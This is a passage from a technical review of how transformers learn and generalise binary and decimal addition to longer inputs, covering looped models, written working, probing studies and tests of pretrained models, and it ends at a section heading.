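Shaw and colleagues' experiments on parity suggest that transformers often don't learn a step-by-step program from examples, even when they have enough layers to run it. They trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits. Some of the models had 40 layers that shared the same weights, which gave them enough depth to go through the string one bit at a time, and a program that does this works at any length. Every model was perfect up to 20 bits, but none got more than 65% right on strings of 21 to 40 bits, where guessing gets 50%. The models behaved as if they had counted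 the 1s and memorised which counts were odd. When Shaw and colleagues instead trained the feed-forward layers on every step of the bit-by-bit program, and compiled the program into the remaining weights, accuracy on the longer strings was 100%.

Fan and colleagues' looped models did generalise on parity, to more than 40 bits. One likely reason is that the number of loops varied with input length during training, while the depth of Shaw and colleagues' models was fixed. The two groups also used different networks, so comparing their results can't confirm this explanation.

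### Good runs and bad runs

Kuo and colleagues tested how reliably training finds a solution that generalises. They trained Fan and colleagues' design, with the same three-layer block and no positional encoding, using 32 random seeds. Both operands always had the same length, which was below 20 bits in training.

Standard transformers with 3 or 60 layers fitted the training lengths but failed on longer sums in nearly every run. Looped models also fitted the training lengths, but some runs stayed accurate on much longer sums while others failed just past 20 bits. Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the training data did not remove the differences between looped runs. Raising the number of loops from 10 to 20 increased the average length the models could handle and made the runs differ more.

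Their main score is oracle accuracy. For each test sum with *n*-digit operands, they read the model's answer after each loop from 1 to *n* + 2 and count the sum as correct if any of these answers is right. At 60 bits, the model gets 62 attempts. This differs from giving the model the right number of loops, which Fan and colleagues also call an oracle, because the score uses the right answer to choose which attempt counts.

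Oracle accuracy shows whether a model ever reaches the right answer, but it overstates how accurate the model would be in practice. If a model's answer kept changing and had an independent 20% chance of being right at each of five loop counts, its oracle accuracy would be 67%. Kuo and colleagues therefore also report policy accuracy, which uses a loop count chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The table gives averages over the nine test lengths from 20 to 60.

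| Loops in training | Oracle accuracy | Policy accuracy | Spread between runs (standard deviation, oracle) | Longest operands with at least 90% average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points | 25 bits |
| equal to *n* | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points | 20 bits |
| random, within 5 of *n* | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points | 25 bits |
| learned stopping | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points | 30 bits |

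The ranking depends on how the models are scored. Models that always looped 20 times in training have higher oracle accuracy than those trained with random loop counts, but they get far fewer sums right under a fixed stopping rule. That rule may put them at a disadvantage because it stops after 20 loops even at 60 bits, and choosing the most confident answer might work better.

These averages also cover a wide range of lengths. A model that was perfect at 20, 25, 30 and 35 bits and always wrong at longer lengths would score 44.4%, close to the best figure in the table. The evidence therefore supports reliable addition up to about one and a half times the training length, though individual runs went further.

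Models with *n* loops did much worse in Kuo and colleagues' experiments than in Fan and colleagues'. A difference in training may explain part of this. Fan and colleagues began with the shortest sums and raised the maximum length every 1,600 steps. Kuo and colleagues apparently used the full range of lengths from the start. The longest sum in each of their batches of 64 averaged 18.97 digits over the whole of training, which is the average expected when lengths are drawn evenly from 1 to 19 throughout.

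Results on other tasks are just as mixed. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers of this type on bracketed expressions with one or two levels of nesting. Accuracy fell towards chance just beyond the training depths, even though the models received the correct depth at test time. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), however, a looped model trained to follow up to 12 links in a knowledge graph kept applying the same learned step beyond the twelfth link.

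### Random and learned stopping

When the number of loops always equals *n*, training checks the answer to a 12-digit sum only after 12 loops, never after 11 or 13. A model can therefore learn a link between length and loop count that fits the training lengths but fails on longer ones.

Kuo and colleagues weakened this link by adding a random number from −5 to 5 to the loop count of each training sum, with a limit of 20. Policy accuracy rose from 14.3% to 29.6%, and results varied less between runs. A wider range of −10 to 10 also reduced the variation but gave lower average oracle accuracy than the narrower range. Randomising around a fixed 20 loops reduced the variation without changing average accuracy.

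Another version of the training dropped the randomness and checked the answer to every sum at every loop count in the range. The spread fell further, to 3.9 points, and policy accuracy was 26.2%. So a model becomes more stable when its answer has to be right at several neighbouring loop counts, whether or not they are chosen at random.

In the best version, the model learns when to stop. After each loop *t*, a small extra layer computes a probability *r*ₜ of stopping there. The probability of stopping after exactly *t* loops is

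*r*ₜ (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₜ₋₁).

Training draws one stopping point from this distribution for each sum and checks the answer only at that point. A smaller error earns a higher reward, which makes similar stopping points more likely in future. A bonus for variety keeps the model from always stopping at the same point. Without the bonus, oracle accuracy dropped from 45.0% to 12.5%. The learned loop counts rose with the length of the sum, although nobody specified that they should.

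Oracle accuracy fell from 48.7% to 45.0% when the limit on training loops rose from 10 to 20. Many of the training sums have more than ten columns, so the models limited to 10 loops can't be handling one column per loop. That may be unnecessary, because random sums rarely contain long carry chains. The results therefore give little evidence about whether loops help with long carries, which was the reason for including them.

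Greater stability between runs doesn't always bring greater accuracy. On a copying task, learned stopping gave the smallest spread between runs but lower accuracy than random stopping, 41.3% against 54.4% under the fixed rules. Learned stopping made the models settle reliably on a method that didn't generalise well.

### Turing Programs

Written working gives a model more computation because every token it writes takes another pass through the layers. The working also stores intermediate results where the model can read them. Its format matters, since Shen and colleagues' models wrote out each column and still failed at 11 digits after training on 10.

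Hou and colleagues designed a format they call a Turing Program, after the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each step of the working copies the previous one with a few small changes. Their experiments use decimal numbers. In a binary version, the working for 1011 + 110 would look like this, where *a* is a 0 that the model is reading and *b* is a 1 that it is reading.

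| Column | Text of the step | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1011+110 | |
| ones | 101b+11a(0,1) | 1 + 0 = 1, no carry |
| twos | 10b+1b(1,01) | 1 + 1, write 0 and carry 1 |
| fours | 1a+b(1,001) | 0 + 1 + 1, write 0 and carry 1 |
| eights | b+^(1,0001) | 1 + blank + 1, write 0 and carry 1 |
| answer | 10001 | the last carry goes in front |

The brackets hold the carry and the part of the sum found so far. Each step drops the two digits the previous step read, so the next pair is always the last digit of each operand. The model can find these digits by the plus sign and the bracket next to them, whatever the operands' lengths. A caret marks an operand that has run out. The working ends when no digits are left, so the text determines the number of steps.

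The remaining difficulty is copying, so Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, a positional encoding known to help with copying long strings. It restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and leaves the others without positional information. Their 12-layer model had six restricted heads per layer, which could attend to between one and six tokens.

The length of each operand was drawn separately, from 2 to 50 digits, and the shorter operand was not padded. At 100 digits per operand, the model got 98% of sums right. The working for a sum of that size contains roughly 15,000 digits, so if any single error makes the answer wrong, the model makes about one error per 740,000 digits. Results at longer lengths varied considerably between five random seeds, though less than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with index hints and FIRE.

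Hou and colleagues also tested sums of unequal length, using every combination of 17, 32, 47, 62, 77 and 92 digits for the two operands. In 27 of the 36 combinations, at least one operand is longer than any in training, and the most uneven combinations add a 17-digit number to a 92-digit one. They report that the model generalised well beyond the training range on these sums too. With 96 sums for each combination, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. This is some of the best evidence that a transformer can add unpadded numbers of very different lengths without position numbers that mark the columns.

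The result may not carry over to binary. A model can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing the token that came next, but this works only if that sequence of tokens is unique. Hou and colleagues assume that it is in their proof that transformers can run Turing Programs. Among 200 random decimal digits, the chance that any sequence of six occurs twice is about 2%. Among 200 random bits, hundreds of pairs of six-bit sequences match, and the sequences would need to be about 20 bits long for repeats to be as rare. Several layers together can use tokens further back than the last six, so a binary version might still work, but it may not reach 100 digits with the same settings.

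*The Imitation Game* develops the idea for pretrained language models. In its written working, each step begins by copying the operands it needs, which keeps them close to where the model uses them.

### Agents that walk along the sum

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, by Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), moves the working outside the network. The sum stands on a grid of cells, and a small network called an agent sees one cell at a time. At each step it writes a symbol in that cell and moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. Its memory is a list of 12 numbers, *h*, which it updates by a matrix *A* chosen by the symbol *x* in the cell:

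*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*x*ₜ) *h*ₜ.

Two more sets of weights turn *h* and *x* into scores for each possible symbol and move, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one of each. The whole network for binary addition has 1,020 parameters.

The training data consisted of 20 sums with operands of at most three digits. For each sum, the data recorded every symbol an expert program wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. The agent therefore had to learn what to remember, such as the carry. However, Papazov and colleagues gave the agent's memory as many numbers as the expert has states.

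The trained agent made no mistakes in tests of up to 3,850 digits, the length at which the computer ran out of memory. At that length it takes about 30 million steps, or roughly 2*n*² for *n* digits. This is consistent with the agent moving from one operand to the other and back for each column, a method that aligns the digits without measuring distances.

The test at each length had only ten random sums and the four sums whose operands each repeat a single digit. Papazov and colleagues found repeated digits hardest, but in binary none of the four sums contains a long carry chain. Adding a row of 1s to itself generates a new carry in every column, and adding it to a row of 0s generates none. A row of 1s plus a single 1 would have been a better test, because the carry passes through every column. An agent that handles one column at a time probably has no trouble with this sum, since it only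 has to remember one carry.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports similar success with state space models, which read text using a fixed-size memory. After training on records of tool use, the models generalised perfectly to longer inputs on various tasks.

### What the designer supplies

All of these methods get help that the original test doesn't provide. The table compares the help each method gets with aligning digits and with the number of steps.

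| Method | Help with alignment | Help with the number of steps | Longest operands in training | Longest successful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | operands of equal length | exact loop count in training, optional in the test | 19 bits | about 30 bits |
| Kuo and colleagues, learned stopping | operands of equal length | an upper limit on loops | 19 bits | 30 bits (oracle) |
| Shaw and colleagues | pointers written by hand | halting rule written by hand | no training | 50 decimal digits |
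| Hou and colleagues | working that shows which digits to read | working that shows when to stop | 50 decimal digits | 100 decimal digits |
| Papazov and colleagues | every move of an expert | a record that runs to the last step | 3 bits | 3,850 bits |

Among the trained models, those given more detailed supervision generalise to longer operands. Looped models trained only on sums and answers reach about one and a half times the training length. Models trained on written working reach twice the training length, and those trained on a full record of moves reach more than a thousand times. Papazov and colleagues argue that Hou and colleagues make the task trivial by showing the model the machine's state at each step, so that it only has to memorise a given algorithm. The criticism has some merit, because the carry is written out in every step. But Papazov and colleagues' own agent copies an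 expert's every move, which also leaves little of the algorithm to discover.

Looped transformers are therefore more interesting for learning whether a model can discover addition from examples, even though their scores are lower. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tried them on unpadded sums whose operands differ in length. With two lengths, "*n* loops" has no obvious meaning, and pairing digits from the left no longer works. Learned stopping would avoid the first problem, but the model would have to find a new way to pair the digits.

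## What trained models compute when they add

Accuracy alone doesn't show which method a model has learned. To find out, researchers examine its internal vectors, alter them, or look for patterns in its wrong answers. Most of this work uses small models trained on decimal sums of a single length, and the evidence on binary addition comes mainly from one study.

### Why finding the carry is not enough

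Linear probes are a common tool. A researcher runs a model on thousands of sums, records the vector *x* at one position in one layer, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *x* + *b* is positive when there is a carry and negative when there is none. If the probe also works on new sums, the vector contains the carry in a form that later layers could easily use.

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model adds. The operand digits determine the carry, so a vector that contains those digits also contains information about the carry. In binary, even one digit can predict the carry fairly well. If the digit is 1, its column produces a carry unless the other digit and the incoming carry are both 0, which happens in about a quarter of random cases. A probe with 75% accuracy may therefore be detecting only one input digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports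 probe accuracies of up to 99% for the quantities that pretrained models need in addition. Predicting from one digit can't explain accuracy that high, but a vector can contain a carry that no later layer uses.

To show that a model uses the carry, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Naidu and colleagues tried this on binary sums. They could already decode the carry with probes while the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was still flat. This makes sense in binary, where a sum digit is 1 exactly when an odd number of its three inputs (two operand digits and a carry) are 1. Knowing only two of the inputs doesn't help predict the digit, so a model can learn the carry without predicting any digit better.

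They then removed the carry from the trained models by moving each vector to the nearest point where the probe is undecided:

*x*\* = *x* − (*w* · *x* + *b*) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

They did the same for the operand digit that the model needs next. Before these changes, the loss was below 0.000000001 at every length, and removing a random direction never raised it above 0.00004.

| Bits per operand | Loss without the carry direction | Loss without the operand-digit direction |
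|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.031 | unchanged |
| 32 | 0.030 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.003 |

The models clearly use the carry direction, since removing it does far more harm than removing a random one. But a model that had lost the carry entirely would have to guess almost every bit, which would give a loss of about 0.69. The loss stayed below that, so the models must have kept most of the information about the carry somewhere else. At 16 bits, erasing the direction that the probe found for the operand digit made no difference, even though no model can add without that digit. A probe can therefore find a direction that the model does not depend on, even when the model needs the information itself.

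Activation patching, which copies a vector from one calculation into another, gives more specific evidence. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, small transformers learn to multiply four-digit decimal numbers. With spaces between the digits, the best model gets 89% of products right, compared with 1% without spaces. The researchers paired products so that one column received a carry of 10 in one product and 5 in the other, while its total before the carry was nearly always the same. They then copied only the vector at the space before that column's digit from the second product into the first. When they did this just before the last layer, the model wrote the digit that matched the copied carry in 84% of cases.

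The pairing was essential. When the researchers copied an average vector from unpaired products in every layer for another column, the digit changed as predicted only about 10% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% with pairing. For three of the columns, the carry was present in the vector before the digit, but copying that vector changed the digit only some of the time. The researchers think the model still held the carry at a neighbouring position. Even a successful test can't distinguish the carry from the column's total including the carry, because the paired products agree on everything else in the column.

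### Separate parts for digit sums and carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, took apart a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit decimal numbers and writes the highest digit first. They found that its three attention heads look at neighbouring columns. For the thousands digit of the answer, they propose the following division of work:

| Column | What the head works out | Possible results |
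|---|---|---|
| thousands | the last digit of the column's total, ignoring carries | 10 |
| hundreds | whether the column generates a carry, propagates one or does neither | 3 |
| tens | whether the column generates a carry | 2 |

The feed-forward network would then convert each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez did not test this last step.

Replacing the output of the head that adds the digits with its average over many sums raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Switching off all three heads at a single step of the answer mainly affected one digit. When they were switched off at the second step, for example, 97 test sums had only the second digit wrong, and the next most common pattern of errors occurred seven times.

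This method checks only the two columns to the right of a digit for a carry. It can handle 45 + 55 = 100, but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry from the ones has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The model had high loss on such sums, even though Quirke and Barez added extra examples of them to the training data. The pretrained models that Baeumel and colleagues studied appear to check only one column to the right.

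Well above the ones column, looking back only two columns gets about one digit in 200 wrong in random decimal sums and one in eight in random binary sums. Training on binary sums therefore penalises this shortcut about 25 times as often, so these decimal results probably understate how far back a binary model would learn to look.

Quirke and Barez's figures don't fully support their claim that their algorithm explains all the observed behaviour of the model. The tens digit has by far the highest final loss, and long carry chains can't be the reason, because that digit depends only on the tens and ones columns. A second model, with a different seed and a slightly different answer format, had the same strengths and weaknesses, which is useful but limited evidence that training usually leads to this algorithm.

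Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, also found separate heads for digit sums and carries in a one-layer decimal model. Each head attended mainly to three neighbouring digits, which the researchers consider too few for long carry chains. Their formula for a digit of the answer has the same limit and gives 0 instead of 1 as the thousands digit of 555 + 445, so it describes the model's shortcut rather than correct addition.

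A model that computes digit sums and carries separately isn't necessarily limited to short carry chains. Cho and colleagues used a similar division in a one-layer solution they constructed by hand for position coupling. One attention head adds the two digits of a column, and the other provides what the model needs to work out the carry and determine where the answer ends. The model writes the lowest digit first, so it can recover each carry from the column it has just finished, however long the chain is.

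Another approach is to train a transformer that can be printed as a Python program, which Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) did in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* by restricting the model's parts to simple operations. On decimal sums with one or two digits per operand, their best initial model got 75% of the tokens right but only 2.7% of the whole answers. Changing the mix of operand lengths, adding training data and enlarging the set of internal values together raised whole-answer accuracy to 58.5%. A later version with more attention heads reached 76.3%.

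Two of the remaining errors suggest different faults. For 19 + 22, a program answered 31, which omits the carry from the ones column. For 9 + 99, a program with index hints answered 107, which has the right carries but the wrong ones digit. Even when the code is readable, the whole method can still be hard to understand. For another task, ranking values by frequency, the programs were over 2,000 lines long, and the researchers could explain individual answers but not the full algorithm.

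### The order in which digits are learned

Quirke and Barez tracked the loss for each digit separately. Their model learned the first digit of the answer fastest, since it is always 0 or 1. It also quickly learned the ones digit, which never receives a carry. In the other columns, the model learned to add the two digits before it learned to use a carry from the next column down, and its loss stayed erratic on carries that passed through a column whose digits sum to 9. Qiu and colleagues report a similar order.

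This seems to conflict with the experiments in *Shattered Compositionality*, where models learned the ones digit last. But those models added four numbers, so the ones digit depended on 10,000 combinations of digits instead of the 100 for two numbers. In the binary models of Naidu and colleagues, probes could decode the carries into the lowest columns first. The multiplication models in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* learned the outer digits of the product first and the middle digits last. The middle digits depend on the most pairs of input digits.

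Models thus tend to first learn the digits that depend on few inputs or have only a few likely values. This makes errors harder to interpret, because a model that has not finished training can fail on long carry chains in the same way as one that has settled on looking back only a few digits. Researchers should therefore check whether accuracy on those sums is still improving.

### How minimal GPTs fail on longer sums

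Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small decoders on all 10,000 zero-padded sums of two-digit decimal numbers and tested them on three-digit numbers. The training sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so they cover every step that longer sums require. Shintani found four problems in succession, each becoming visible after extra training data had reduced the previous one.

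| Problem | Extra training data | Measure | Before or control | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar sums in a new layout, such as 049+007 for 49+07 | the same sums in both layouts | whole answer right | 0.08% | 44% |
| the hundreds digit only signals a carry | examples aimed at this mistake | top two digits right | 0.02% | 69% |
| the top digits are right but the lower ones are wrong | lower digits taught together with the right top digits | whole answer right | 31% | 54% |
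| the tens digit is too high or too low | examples aimed at the tens digit | whole answer right | 66% | 82% |

The percentages don't form a single sequence, because the rows use different test sets and the last row uses a larger model. The sums in the second and third rows have no carry into the hundreds, while those in the last row have a carry into the thousands.

The first problem is not an arithmetic one, because 049+007 is the same sum as 49+07. Simplified versions of three methods (position coupling, Abacus embeddings, and Sabbaghi and colleagues' relative encoding) did not solve it. Two of them improved per-token accuracy, but whole-answer accuracy stayed near 0%. This is weak evidence against the original methods, since the models had only one layer and were trained on a single length.

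The second problem comes from the training data. Two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer is 0 or 1 and always equals the carry. The models learned this rule and applied it to three-digit operands. Adding the same amount of repeated two-digit sums made almost no difference, so the content of the targeted examples mattered.

The training data has to include larger operands to teach a model any other hundreds digit. In the later stages, the model is therefore learning three-digit addition, and only the earlier failures are about length generalisation.

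A model trained on binary addition could make the same mistake. If it trains only on 8-bit sums, the ninth digit of the answer, counting from the right, always equals the final carry. In a 9-bit sum, that digit also depends on two operand digits, so a model that still wrote only the carry would get it right half the time. Training on several lengths should discourage this, because the column that contains only a carry at one length also contains operand digits at longer lengths.

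### Training alongside longer tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested whether training on related tasks can teach a model to handle longer sums. They trained six-layer decoders with rotary encoding to add decimal numbers of up to 16 digits, written lowest digit first. They also trained the same models on one or two other tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. In the no-carry task, the model adds each column and ignores carries, and in the carry-only task, it marks the columns that receive a carry.

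Binary versions of these tasks show how closely they relate to addition. For 1011 + 0110, written lowest digit first as 1101 and 0110, the outputs would be:

| Task | Output, lowest digit first |
|---|---|
| no-carry | 10110 |
| carry-only | 00111 |
| addition | 10001 |

A digit of the sum is 1 when exactly one of the other two outputs has a 1 in that position. A model that can do both tasks at 32 digits only has to learn this simple step, and it can do so from short sums.

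Models trained only on addition struggled beyond 16 digits. When Cai and colleagues also trained models on no-carry and carry-only sums, the successful runs extended towards 32 digits. Models given only one of these two tasks generalised less well, and no-carry sums helped more than carry-only ones. Longer subtraction also helped, but copying the first operand at the longer length did not, so seeing long inputs was not enough.

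The effect was strongest when the training lengths of the tasks were within a factor of two of each other. Accuracy was low beyond 32 digits, so training had extended the range of lengths the model's method could handle, but the method still depended on length. This is also a weaker form of length generalisation than usual, because the model had already seen inputs of that length in a different task.

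To see whether the tasks shared parts of the network, Cai and colleagues switched off each of the 36 attention heads in turn and measured how much accuracy each task lost. At the points in training where addition generalised best, addition and subtraction tended to depend on the same heads. They found no such relationship with the copying task. This correlation doesn't show that sharing heads caused addition to generalise better.

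Five runs that differed only in their starting weights gave different results. Within a run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on shorter sums stayed high. Training on short sums evidently did little to keep the model using a method that worked on longer ones.

### Two hundred seeds per model

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation on a much larger scale. They trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the random seed, on addition with index hints and the lowest digit first. They based the task on Zhou and colleagues' decimal experiments, so the numbers were presumably decimal too. They trained the models on lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40.

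At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, even though the test sums were only about 14% longer than the longest training sums. Exact match can exaggerate such a split, but the two groups also appeared in the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a measure that changes gradually as a model improves.

The smallest models never generalised. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads when they varied width. Above these sizes, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered the others. An experimenter with one run per size could easily mistake the size of the model at this jump for the smallest at which a model can learn to generalise.

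Averages are also misleading when runs split in this way, because a mean accuracy of 50% may describe none of the models. Small samples can miss success altogether. If one run in five succeeds, a sample of five runs will contain only failures about a third of the time. This matters for other work on addition, where studies often use ten or fewer seeds and both index-hint models and looped transformers have varied widely between runs.

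The two groups suggest that training settles on one of two kinds of solution, as it did in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiment. Zhao and colleagues could not confirm this because they measured only the outputs of their addition models. Their successful and unsuccessful runs would be good candidates for the probing and patching methods described above.

### Telling the errors apart

A model that fails on long sums may read the wrong columns, look back too few columns for a carry, or stop at the wrong point. In binary, these faults produce different patterns of errors. The table shows what each fault would do to 101101 + 010111 = 1000100 (45 + 23 = 68), assuming everything else works.

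| Fault | Answer | Expected pattern over many sums |
|---|---|---|
| reads the second operand one column too high | 1011011 | about half of the digits wrong, even without carries |
| checks only two columns for a carry | 0100100 | errors only where a carry has to travel further |
| writes the lowest digit first and stops one digit early | 000100 | all written digits right, but the top one missing |

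Real errors are often harder to classify. For example, a model may misread only one column. When a model writes the highest digit first without padding, misjudging the answer's length also shifts the columns it has to read, so stopping errors and alignment errors are hard to tell apart.

Long sums without carries test alignment, because a short look-back can't cause errors there. McLeish and colleagues' bitwise OR task also tests alignment without carries. To test the look-back, an experimenter can keep the length within the training range and vary only the carry chain, as Kim and No did with decimal sums. Zhou and colleagues' forced carries, combined with index hints, isolate errors from a short look-back at a new length.

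A model that is given the length of the answer can't make stopping errors. Delétang and colleagues' encoder was given this length, so stopping errors can't explain its low score on binary sums. The corresponding error in looped transformers is using the wrong number of loops. Kuo and colleagues' comparison of oracle and policy accuracy gives a rough measure of this error.

Changing a few digits in a binary sum can show directly which columns a model uses. In a sum without carries, changing one operand digit from 0 to 1 in a kill column should change only that column's sum digit. If a neighbouring sum digit changes instead, the model is using the wrong column. To measure the look-back, an experimenter can place a row of propagate columns above a generate column, then turn the generate column into a kill column. Every sum digit in the row should change, as should the digit just above it. If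 the changes stop after five columns, the look-back is only five columns. Repeating both tests at increasing lengths would show whether alignment or carrying fails first.

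## How pretrained language models do

General language models such as GPT-5 learn from vast collections of text and code. Outsiders don't know which binary sums these contain, so they can't be sure that a 40-bit sum is longer than any the model has seen. The sums also don't require new token positions, because a 128-bit sum and its answer take fewer than 400 characters and these models train on much longer texts. A score that falls with length therefore shows that the model is less reliable on longer sums, but it is only a loose test of length generalisation.

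A general model can also answer a sum immediately, write out its reasoning first or run code. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on decimal sums of 1 to 100 digits. On long sums, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. That model usually ran a short Python script, but it still made mistakes when it skipped the script or miscopied the result. A test of addition therefore has to specify whether the model may reason or run code.

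### Tokens that hold several digits

The small models in earlier sections usually read one digit per token. GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a number into groups of three digits from the left and put any one or two leftover digits in a last group. Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same and that Gemini 2.5 reads digits one at a time.

Grouping digits from the left makes alignment harder in binary. If two numbers of equal length both start with 1, their sum always has one more digit, so its groups are shifted by one column relative to theirs. The table shows this for 10110110 + 11000101 = 101111011 (182 + 197 = 379), with columns numbered from 0 at the ones digit.

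| Number | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| first operand | 101 (columns 7 to 5) | 101 (columns 4 to 2) | 10 (columns 1 and 0) |
| second operand | 110 (columns 7 to 5) | 001 (columns 4 to 2) | 01 (columns 1 and 0) |
| sum | 101 (columns 8 to 6) | 111 (columns 5 to 3) | 011 (columns 2 to 0) |

To write the second token of the sum, the model needs digits from two tokens of each operand. This shift occurs in only about 60% of sums of random decimal numbers of equal length.

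In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that such shifts affect decimal sums. When the answer was longer than the operands, the model always made an error in the fourth digit, where the second token starts. Its errors did not depend on the number of carries.

GPT-5 is also more accurate on decimal numbers whose length is a multiple of three, which leave no shorter token at the end. But Bie and colleagues found that models with one digit per token misaligned the operands more often overall, so grouping digits into tokens can't be the main cause of misalignment. Ni (2026) reports in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that methods such as Abacus embeddings, which build column labels into the positional encoding, often can't be added to a model after pretraining.

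### Binary sums with reasoning

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on binary addition and seven other repetitive tasks. All three models could reason before answering. The two binary numbers in each test sum had the same length, and the prompt included one solved example, 1010 + 100 = 1110. Raju and Netrapalli usually ran 200 sums at each length and fitted a curve to each model's results.

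All three models did worse on binary sums than on decimal ones. The accuracies below are calculated from the fitted curves, so the measured values may differ by a few points. Pro has no decimal column because its decimal results did not follow the curve.

| Digits per operand | Flash, decimal | Flash, binary | R1, decimal | R1, binary | Pro, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
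| 12 | 81% | 46% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| 16 | 63% | 12% | 62% | 50% | 36% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% | 45% | 26% | 13% |

A 20-bit number has at most seven decimal digits, and Flash's accuracy curve is at about 99% for decimal sums of that length. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of digits rather than the size of the numbers.

### A formula for the fall in accuracy

Raju and Netrapalli propose that a model gives a little attention to digits it doesn't need, and that these small errors add up along the input. As long as the total error stays small, the correct token is still the closest match to the model's final vector, so the error has no effect. Once the total passes a threshold *τ*, the model writes a wrong token.

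They turn this into a formula by considering the largest error vector that arises while the model writes an answer. The vector has *q* independent components. Each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *σ*²*c*², where *c* is the length of the operands. The answer is right if the vector is shorter than *τ*, which gives an accuracy of

*a* = *γ*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / *Γ*(*q*/2), with *r* = *qσ*²/*τ*².

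Here *γ*(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*x*−1) e^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*, and *Γ*(*x*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Equivalently, *a* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with *q* degrees of freedom is below *q*/(*rc*²).

The formula has two parameters, *r* and *q*, fitted separately for each model and prompt. The product *rc*² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold. It reaches 1 at *c* = 1/√*r*, which is about 11 bits for Flash, 14 for Pro and 15 for R1. Accuracy is close to 100% well below this length and falls steeply around it, more steeply when *q* is larger.

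Flash's accuracy on binary addition falls from 97% at 8 bits to 3% at 20 bits, which rules out two simpler explanations. If its errors were independent and equally likely in every column, 97% at 8 bits would imply 93% at 20. A model that checked only the previous five columns for a carry would score about 98% at 8 bits and 89% at 20.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli let the variance grow with *c*² because errors from many similar tokens may push in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the variance would grow with *c*, and this version fits equally well on average across the tasks. They prefer *c*² because it gives smaller values of *q*, which they interpret as roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. This interpretation works poorly for binary sums, where each digit has only one wrong value but *q* is 9.5 for Flash and 8.1 for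 Pro. For decimal sums, where each digit has nine wrong values, Flash's *q* is only 1.5.

### Sums of up to 128 bits

Altabaa and colleagues tested four pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) on longer binary sums, using the same four layouts as for their small models. They did not test the study's fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on addition. The operands were zero-padded and 8 to 128 bits long, with 128 sums at each of eight lengths. Every prompt included three solved 12-bit sums.

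With reasoning off, none of the four models reached 90% exact match at 128 bits. Each operand in the addition prompts was an unbroken string of bits, whereas the prompts for most other tasks had spaces between bits. OpenAI's models may therefore have received several bits per token, which could have lowered their scores.

Altabaa and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning. It then solved most of their tasks at every size up to 128, but binary addition remained an exception. GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the sums, depending on the layout, and Altabaa and colleagues counted these unfinished answers as wrong. It ran out most often at intermediate lengths, so in three of the four layouts accuracy did not fall steadily as the sums got longer.

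Excluding unfinished answers would raise accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some lengths. A 58-point increase means that at least 58% of the answers at that length were unfinished. The token limit was therefore a major cause of failure at some lengths, but GPT-5 would still have missed the 90% standard at 128 bits with unfinished answers excluded.

The newest model in these binary tests is GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, which ran without reasoning. No published test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026 on long binary sums, or any pretrained model on unpadded binary sums whose operands vary in length. The failures above therefore can't establish what current models can do.

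A related result suggests that even a small model can add 32-bit numbers reliably when the work is split into small steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model with about 5.5 billion active parameters computed an MD5 hash, a 128-bit fingerprint of a message, in 196 steps. In one version, a second language model did all the arithmetic, including 32-bit additions that drop the final carry. A single wrong bit at any step would almost certainly have made the final hash wrong.

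### The mistakes they make

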